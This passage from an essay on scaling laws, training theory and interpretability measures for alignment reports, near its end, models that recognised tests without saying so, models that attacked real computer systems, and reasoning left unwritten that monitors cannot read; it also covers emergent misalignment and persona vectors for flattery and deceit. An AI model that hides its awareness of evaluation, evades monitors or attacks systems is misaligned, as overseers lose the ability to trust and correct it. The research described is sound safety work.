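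*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced the gap to two choices by Kaplan's team, which left out the weights that turn tokens into numbers and studied small models, where those weights are a large share of the total. With the corrected coefficients, the paper's formula gives an exponent of about 0.76 for very small models, falling to 0.51 for very large ones. Kaplan's 0.73 therefore fit the models it came from reasonably well, much as Coste's 2.3 fit Hutton's cannonballs, but it was a poor guide to the larger models built later.

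Hoffmann's team also made mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the printed formula did not fit them. The fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. The team had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. The printed confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty coefficients implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones are consistent with the 20 that the same paper used for Chinchilla.

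A popular shortcut for finding the best model size is to train models of several sizes with the same amount of computation, fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of size, and read off the lowest point. But the true curve is not a parabola, and it is lopsided when α and β differ. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this puts the lowest point in the wrong place even when the data contain no noise. For Meta's Llama 3, the paper estimates that the error would make the model too small and waste about $1.4 million of computation (90% interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million).

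### A good fit and a bad forecast

The formula itself may also be wrong. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that doubling a model from one to two billion weights lowers the loss by about 0.08 however much data the model trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how loss changes across hundreds of training runs and found that extra size helps more when there is more data. They added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

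$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. The team fitted both versions to two sets of runs, its own and an earlier set called Farseer, and held back some of the largest runs for testing. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

| Runs to predict | Hoffmann's formula, Meta's runs | With k, Meta's runs | Hoffmann's formula, Farseer | With k, Farseer |
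|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.81% | 0.33% | 0.77% | 0.41% |
| Larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| More data | 1.44% | 0.58% | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Well beyond the range in both | 5.17% | 0.70% | 2.46% | 2.31% |

Hoffmann's formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss within the fitted range in both sets, but this close fit did not ensure accurate predictions beyond that range. Its prediction for the largest of Meta's runs was off by 5%. The extra exponent removed most of this error for Meta's runs but barely improved the predictions for the largest Farseer runs. Only three runs tested the most distant predictions in Meta's set and seven in Farseer, so neither comparison is strong evidence on its own.

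Adding k also lowered the apparent floor, E, from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs. Videau and colleagues do not take this to mean that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. None of the runs came near the floor, so the data could not be used to separate permanent loss from loss that was falling slowly. A formula can therefore predict the total loss well even when it is unclear what its individual terms measure. The choice of runs can also affect the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that in nearly all cases the fitted parameters depended on which window of data was used.

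The best test of a prediction is to commit to a number before the run. Charbonnier asked for this at Gâvre, and the open-source project Marin has done it. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of Marin's models, the team registered a forecast of the loss for a model with 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens. It based the forecast on smaller runs, using 1/300 of the final run's computation. The forecast was within 0.2% of the measured loss.

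That percentage makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because the floor makes up so much of the loss. For Chinchilla, an error of 0.2% would be about 0.004, or 2.5% of the part above the floor. The forecast is still impressive over such a distance, though it applied to a family of models built to one recipe, where scaling laws work best.

### Where the exponents come from

Like the Gâvre function, these formulas are fitted to measurements. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic systems from the data and the architecture. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does so in a restricted case, where data are scarce and the model is large enough that its size doesn't limit performance.

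Their argument starts with how far back a model can usefully look when it predicts the next token. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens with distance, roughly as n^(−κ). In a data set of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn from a real correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so the longest useful distance n* is where the two are equal:

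$$(n^{*})^{-\kappa} \approx P^{-1/2}, \quad\text{so}\quad n^{*} \approx P^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that further context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), so the loss above the floor should fall as:

$$L - E \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short, machine-written stories, the team measured γ as 0.325 and κ as 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should let a model use text 3.7 times as far back and remove about 35% of the loss above the floor. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Models trained from scratch on the two collections improved at rates consistent with both predictions.

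The team derived this result without adjusting either exponent to match the loss curves. But it had to use trained models to estimate γ, because counting every possible context directly would take far too much text. Several different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the models. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, and the tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once, so nobody yet knows whether the theory holds for them.

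### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Scaling laws assume that engineers train every model well. *Scaling with Collapse* reports that entire loss curves from models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, but only when the hyperparameters suit the amount of data. Engineers can find good hyperparameters for a small model by trial and error, but doing the same for a large model takes far too much compute. They usually can't reuse the small model's best learning rate, because it is too high for the large one.

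A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the sum's size stays near 1 whatever the width. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the small changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a common method for training language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so the neuron's sum changes by about nη.

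Suppose a step changes the sum by 0.1 in a network of width 256. At width 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by about 1.6, which can wreck the training. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.1. In general, engineers can keep the effect of a step constant by setting:

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_0}{n}$$

They find η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The full scheme, Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), has such a rule for each type of layer. It also shrinks the network's final output more than older schemes did, which forces the hidden layers to change during training. Otherwise, an extremely wide network can fit its data while its hidden layers barely change, and it learns no useful features.

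Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 by training language models of different widths over a range of learning rates. As the models became wider, the best learning rate fell under the standard scheme but hardly changed under μP. This makes η₀ a stable variable with respect to width, so a value tuned at one width can be used at another, much as d²/w let Bashforth use one shell's results for another.

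The derivation strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Other relations depend on the training algorithm. With plain gradient descent on small batches of examples, an engineer who doubles the batch size can double the learning rate, halve the number of steps and get nearly the same result. With algorithms such as Adam, doubling the batch size should in theory raise the learning rate only by a factor of the square root of two.

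### The edge of stability

Theory has also explained a limit on the learning rate. The toy network in the first section had one weight and the loss (w − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrank the distance from w to 3 by a fifth. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step would carry w from 0 to 6.6 and the second would carry it to −1.32, further from 3 each time. For a loss with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance by:

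$$1 - \eta s$$

The steps grow without limit when the curvature s is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The toy loss has a curvature of 2, so this happens at any learning rate above 1.

A real network's loss curves by a different amount in each direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small photographs at several learning rates, using all the training data at each step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed there or just above. Halving the learning rate doubled the level at which the sharpness settled. The loss still fell over the long run, so training did not need a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness safely below 2/η.

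Simon and colleagues credit Damian and colleagues with the explanation. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights begin to swing across a narrow valley in the loss. In the toy example the swings would grow forever, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network the curvature varies, and large swings push the weights towards places where the valley is wider. The sharpness drops, the swings die down, and the sharpness begins to rise again. Later work by Cohen and colleagues replaced the swings with their average effect and closely predicted the path of the weights.

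This may be the closest thing in deep learning to a relation that some researchers first noticed in measurements and others then explained from the equations. But the clean result requires using all the data at every step, whereas large models train on small batches. Nobody can yet explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks. It is also unclear how sharpness relates to how well a trained network will work. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, written by a researcher in this area, suggests that low sharpness may merely accompany some more fundamental property that makes networks generalise well.

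### From loss to ability

A lower loss does not guarantee that a language model will do better at any given task people buy it for. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a smooth curve that a researcher could have extended to larger models. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

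The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison. When the team measured loss on a text collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner at answering questions in a conversation than models trained on C4. When the team measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models looked better, although the models and their task scores were the same.

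Some of the irregularity came from the experiments. One reading test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but showed one in a set with a wider range of losses. A test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may remove some of the problems. They drew all their data from two existing projects.

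Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple dispute the more pessimistic reading in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predicted accuracy directly from the training budget, without predicting the loss first. With the ratio of tokens to weights held fixed, the negative logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tasks. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the negative logarithm is 0.69. Halving that number raises accuracy to 71%, and halving it again raises accuracy to 84%. Marin also forecasts scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but does so in two steps.

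These findings are compatible, because the successful predictions hold more things fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters and tokenizer. Lourie's reversals came from comparing models trained on different data, where the result depended on which text the team used to measure loss. A developer who changes the data with each new generation of models will need to recheck the relation between loss and ability.

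### Why computation is a poor yardstick

Computation has a similar weakness, because a scaling law relates it to loss for one training recipe, and engineers keep improving their recipes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of ability, even when the models had not taken the same tests. They used this scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Their estimates were higher than those from earlier studies, but broadly consistent with them.

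If efficiency improved fivefold a year, for example, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations one year would need 2 × 10²⁴ the next and 4 × 10²³ the year after. A forecaster who fitted ability to computation in the first year would badly underestimate the ability of later models. The weight of a powder charge had the same defect as a guide to muzzle velocity, because a rule that worked for one kind of powder failed when the navy changed to a better one.

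The size of the improvement is hard to measure because the best models have usually had both more computation and better methods. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* separates the two effects by statistically analyzing leading models. This estimate requires knowing how much computation each model used and assumes that past benchmarks measured ability fairly. It shows how fast efficiency has improved but doesn't identify a mechanism that would make that rate continue.

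### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that results like these are the start of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network's weights and predict broad quantities such as loss and sharpness, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. Besides empirical laws and the theory of hyperparameters, they cite as evidence simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the simpler behaviour of very large networks, and similarities among networks with different designs.

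A two-layer network with its nonlinear parts removed is one of the solvable cases. Under suitable starting conditions, it learns each pattern in the data separately. If a pattern has strength s and the network has learned an amount a of it, then, in suitable units of time:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

While a is small, it grows as e^(2st), so a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Learning then slows as a approaches s. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler patterns before complicated ones. The toy case helps explain that tendency but cannot be used to predict when a large language model will learn a particular skill.

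Simon and colleagues address the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory of deep learning. They reply that the successful systems are recent, that far more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points make the lack of a theory so far weaker evidence against one, but they aren't evidence that one will be found. Another objection is that current theory covers only objects much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories can already be useful, and cite μP and scaling laws. Scaling laws support this reply less than μP does, because engineers found them by fitting curves.

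Another objection is that a theory of weights is too detailed to describe a model's behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare their programme to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and expect each to support the others. They also respond to the suggestion that AI will work out the theory first. They think people and AI are more likely to work it out together, and argue that human oversight of AI would benefit in any case from a theory people can understand. The argument about oversight seems sound even if the forecast about collaboration is wrong.

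Outside critics have mostly attacked the programme's usefulness. *Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, finds the argument that some theory will exist more convincing than the argument that it will be broad or useful. It argues that learning mechanics has mainly explained what people already knew, and that engineers working on language models report little benefit from it. μP is the notable exception, but the reviewer says that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. The short argument above about random and coordinated sums supports the reviewer on this point. The theory still has some value, though, because a toy model that predicts the right learning rate is itself a modest theory.

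A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* complains that learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far that it has become uninteresting, and asks for a new insight comparable to relativity. That is a demanding standard, and work that falls short of it can still be useful. Gunners benefited greatly from a table of air resistance that nobody could derive.

A well-known result from 2016 showed that networks can learn to fit randomly assigned labels, which teaches them nothing about new cases. The same architecture and training method can therefore generalise well or not at all, depending on the data. One commenter on the LessWrong review concludes that researchers should look for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers also need a theory of how networks learn from data, and Cagnetta's derivation combines the two. But *Thoughts on learning mechanics*,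 which is sympathetic to the programme, says its writer has yet to find a satisfying theory of data.

Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would leave out much of what matters for alignment. Two models could have the same loss and sharpness and still respond differently to a request for help with a burglary. The LessWrong reviewer notes that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithms inside a particular network or to serve as a tool for auditing one. Researchers in other theoretical programmes, such as singular learning theory, try to connect training more closely with what a network has learned.

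## Candidates for stable variables in alignment

Researchers have proposed several quantities that might predict how a model will behave, some measured inside the network and some in its answers. Coste tested his coefficient of air resistance by calculating it for shots at different speeds and checking whether it stayed constant. The equivalent test for a language model is to change the prompt, retrain it from a different random start, or switch to another model, then check whether the quantity still means the same thing and goes with the same behaviour.

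A quantity that stays stable under only some of these changes can still be useful, as the French navy's gun-by-gun coefficients were. But if a measure works for only one model, a developer who releases several models a year would have to rebuild it for each one.

### Feature dictionaries

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers hoped that individual neurons, the units that produce many of these numbers, would correspond to recognisable concepts. Some did, but others seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation, known as superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

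To pull these combinations apart, researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here b is a constant, each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i is the strength of feature i on this token. Training keeps most of the f_i at zero. A researcher then reads the passages where a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "legal language" or "flattery".

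In 2025, Paulo and Belrose tested the stability of these dictionaries by training several on the same language model and the same text, changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features from one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% also appeared under different starting weights. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, but the problem appeared in all three language models they tried.

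This test was gentler than Coste's because the language model had not changed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses. A feature that appears in every dictionary is a better candidate for a stable variable than one that appears only once. The usual summary scores are less useful for choosing between features, because they often fail to distinguish features that reflect learned computation from those that an autoencoder finds in a network with random weights.

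### Neurons as units

Neurons avoid this problem because everyone who examines the same model finds the same ones. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons looked too tangled to study directly, but they may have given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as dictionary features do.

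Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In 2019 he helped find the circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition, and he now thinks he misread it. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

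These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its job looks broader if the weak responses count. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against treating the figure as precise.

It may be better to define a neuron by what it does to the model's output than by what makes it fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity, scaled by how strongly it fired. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single job if we define it by its output, even though its inputs are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that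 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.

So a neuron's effect seems fairly stable when the prompt changes, but what the neuron detects can change during training. Cammarata followed one neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Neurons seem to change less during fine-tuning, the shorter training that developers give a finished model on a narrower set of examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had.

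Retraining a model from scratch produces mostly different neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that consistently fired on the same text. GPT-2 is an old model, and if Cammarata is right that newer designs are tidier, more of their neurons may match.

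A neuron's meaning also depends on the size of the network. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger versions separate neurons responded to specific cars. A "car neuron" is therefore a sensible variable within one network but may have no exact equivalent in a larger one.

The measured share of neurons a model needs also varies between models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's paper, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in those parts and silencing the rest raised loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23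 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. The 7.8% figure does not carry over, but the share fell with size in all four families of conventional models. The number of neurons can still rise, however. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, which gives an investigator many more to examine.

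Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons fire. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. In a more demanding test, the team replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. For strong activity, this recovered 73% of the lost performance that the method could have restored.

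Knowing what a model's neurons respond to falls far short of knowing what the model will do. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because someone could define 90% of the words in a contract and still not know what it obliges anyone to do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the major AI companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

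Neurons already have some practical value for safety. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, which is evidence that they affect the behaviour rather than just correlate with it.

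### Persona vectors

A trait such as flattery probably involves many neurons, so researchers also look for directions in the activity of a whole layer. In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Chen, Arditi and colleagues used the term "persona vectors" for directions linked to character traits.

To find one, they start with a description of the trait. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user and to be frank, and questions that are likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions, and an AI grader selects answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The researchers average the layer's activity h over each group and subtract:

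$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

They can then score any new activity by how far along this direction it lies:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for frank ones. The vector v is the difference, (2, 0). A new answer with activity (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along v, which is closer to the flattering average of 3 than to the frank average of 1. The second number does not affect the score because its average was the same in both groups. When the researchers added a multiple of v to a model's activity while it was writing, the model showed more of the trait, so the direction helps to produce the behaviour.

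The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on data sets containing malicious, flattering or made-up answers, and on others containing mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. It included the mistakes because training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activity along a trait's vector, the more the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

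The team could also estimate the change before training. They took the average score of a data set's answers and subtracted the average score of the model's own answers to the same prompts. A larger difference generally meant a larger change in the trait. This result is more useful than the correlations because a developer can use it to remove examples before paying for a training run.

The vectors were less good at separating one trait from another. Movement along one trait's vector correlated with changes in other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86. A vector named "evil" may partly measure a general deterioration that also makes a model flatter people and invent facts. The correlations for matching traits were higher, so the names are not arbitrary. But a developer who sees a shift along one vector should check for changes in the other traits.

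A persona vector from one model can't be used directly in another because each training run organizes a model's internal activity differently. The method for finding the vectors transferred from Qwen to Llama, but the team had to compute new vectors. Both models were small by current standards. The vectors also come from answers a model gave when told to show a trait, so they may miss a form of the trait that appears without that instruction.

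### Stated preferences

Another way to learn what a model values is to ask it. Answers to any single question can depend on the wording, so in *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for a pattern across thousands of choices. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events and made models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

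They then gave each event a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. The utility has an average μ and a spread σ, since models do not always answer the same way. The chance that a model picks A over B is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. Suppose every σ is 1. If A's average utility is one unit above B's, the model should pick A over B 76% of the time. If B's average is also one unit above C's, the formula predicts that the model will pick A over C 92% of the time, although nobody has asked it to compare them.

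Predictions of this kind were more accurate for larger, more capable models, which also gave fewer circular answers, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The rankings changed fairly little when the team reworded or translated the questions. In one result that attracted particular attention, GPT-4o's answers appeared to place different values on people's lives depending on their country.

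Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell revisited this finding in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which examines surveys of models' cultural values. When they allowed the model to express no preference, it usually did, and most of the apparent ranking disappeared. More generally, they found that minor changes to a survey's format could change the values attributed to a model.

A forced choice can make a nearly indifferent model appear to have a strong preference. Suppose the model has no real preference between two outcomes but breaks the tie in the same direction nine times out of ten. With every σ equal to 1, the formula would put the two utilities 1.8 units apart. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem, because the model would favor the same outcome equally often.

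The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues showed that a model's forced choices are consistent enough to predict its other forced choices, and Khan and colleagues showed that a ranking based on forced choices may not predict answers to a different kind of question. Neither result settles how a model will behave as an agent, where it seldom has to choose between two labelled options. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models more often favoured the highest-utility outcome when answering open questions. This gives their interpretation some support, although the models were still answering questions about what to do rather than acting.

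### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, offers a quantity that describes how the loss changes around a network's trained weights. Defining it doesn't require naming concepts or traits. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) think that alignment research needs a theory of this kind because two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in quite different ways. Tests that resemble the training data may not distinguish the networks, even though they can behave differently on other inputs.

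Suppose that training has settled at a low point in the loss. Allow the loss to rise by up to a small amount ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights that stay within this limit. In his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland explains the local learning coefficient, λ, as the rate at which this volume shrinks as the limit gets tighter:

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

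For a single weight with loss w², the loss stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A low λ means the solution is simple, in that the weights don't have to be set very precisely. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has a λ of d/2. Neural networks can have much lower values, because many changes to their weights make no difference. For instance, if a neuron always outputs zero, the weights that later layers apply to its output have no effect.

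The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights and revises it as examples arrive. After n examples, the theory compares regions of weights by a quantity called the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

L is the loss at the best point in the region, and the region with the lowest F is the most probable. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B, but a λ that is 20 higher. With 10,000 examples, A's lower loss reduces its F by 100 relative to B's, but its higher λ adds 184, so the simpler solution B is more probable. With 40,000 examples, these amounts are 400 and 212, so A is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 20,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned that B might be misaligned, and that learning could favour it for a while even though the data correctly describe what the developer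 wants.

Nobody can measure volumes directly in billions of dimensions. Researchers instead let the weights wander at random near their trained values, w*, and record how much the average loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\langle L \rangle - L(w^{*})\right)$$

If n is a million and the average loss rises by 0.002, the estimate is about 145. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that, in small networks trained on modular addition (clock-face arithmetic), the estimate tracked the description length of the algorithm the network had learned. The estimate differed between networks that had memorised their examples and networks that had learned a general method.

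Despite this result, Vaintrob doubts that the theory explains what the estimates measure. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* acknowledges that the theory's predictions become exact for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity. But in the worst case, the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights, and real networks have a very large number of weights.

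The theory also requires the flat directions in the loss to be exactly flat. The table covers three losses that each have one weight, and gives the width of the interval of weight values that keep the loss within each limit. The middle loss is w⁴ plus a small quadratic term.

| Allowed rise in loss, ε | w⁴ | w⁴ + 0.01w² | w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
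| 0.000001 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.00020 |

At first the middle loss behaves almost like w⁴, but by the last row its width shrinks tenfold at each step, like that of w². Its true coefficient is 1/2, the ordinary value, but measuring it only at the larger limits would give a value close to 1/4. Vaintrob argues that any small imperfection in a network's solution has this effect. If so, we could learn little from the theory's asymptotic limit about measurements made with realistic amounts of data.

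Vaintrob gives two cases where singular learning theory seems to fail. In one type of modular addition network, another theory correctly predicts that each neuron's weights behave like random draws from a fixed distribution. The free energy then depends mainly on the number of neurons, and its leading coefficient is irrational, whereas singular learning theory requires a rational one.

The other case is a network that approximates a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The prediction depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and the theory requires a clear gap between the large values and those that are effectively zero. In matrices from trained networks, most of these values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 100th value is 16% of the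 first and the 1,000th is 6%, so there is no obvious cutoff. Vaintrob reports that the theory mispredicts even the rate at which the free energy grows.

Supporters of the theory have a partial answer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues already accept that ordinary training may not find the weights that Bayesian learning makes most probable, but say that the theory has usefully guided experiments on real networks. Hoogland likewise treats Bayesian learning as an idealisation whose predictions researchers should check against ordinary training. This is a good reply to the complaint that the theory is only approximate, but it doesn't explain the two failures. Vaintrob considers possible explanations for the matrix case, including that the values outside the power law matter most, or that factoring a matrix is a poor model of learning in general. He finds them less convincing because the theory also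 has trouble with modular addition, though he still hopes that it might work for some smaller set of variables than the weights.

Vaintrob does not dispute the measurements, and thinks some of the best work in the area does not depend on the theory. A measured coefficient could therefore be useful even if its theoretical explanation is wrong, just as the Gâvre function was useful without any explanation. But the coefficient varies with the data, so researchers can't directly compare figures from different data sets. They also couldn't identify an honest model from the coefficient alone, because an honest and a dishonest algorithm might be equally complex.

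### Tools for the next 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change in Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier.

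Much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if neurons had passed every version of Coste's test. Lindsey also says that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which is more relevant to whether stable variables exist. But a team could find a few quantities that predict a model's behaviour without explaining everything about the model.

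One of the nearer-term tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

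The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description might contain a false statement and still help with reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on similar tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Anthropic can train a new translator for each release, so a monitor for one model doesn't need a variable that keeps its meaning in every other model. But the monitor's descriptions must stay accurate when the model meets unfamiliar situations and when further training changes how the model works. A good record on Opus 4.6 would not be enough to trust a new translator on Mythos 5.2, because more of Mythos 5.2's reasoning is unwritten, which leaves investigators less text to check the descriptions against.
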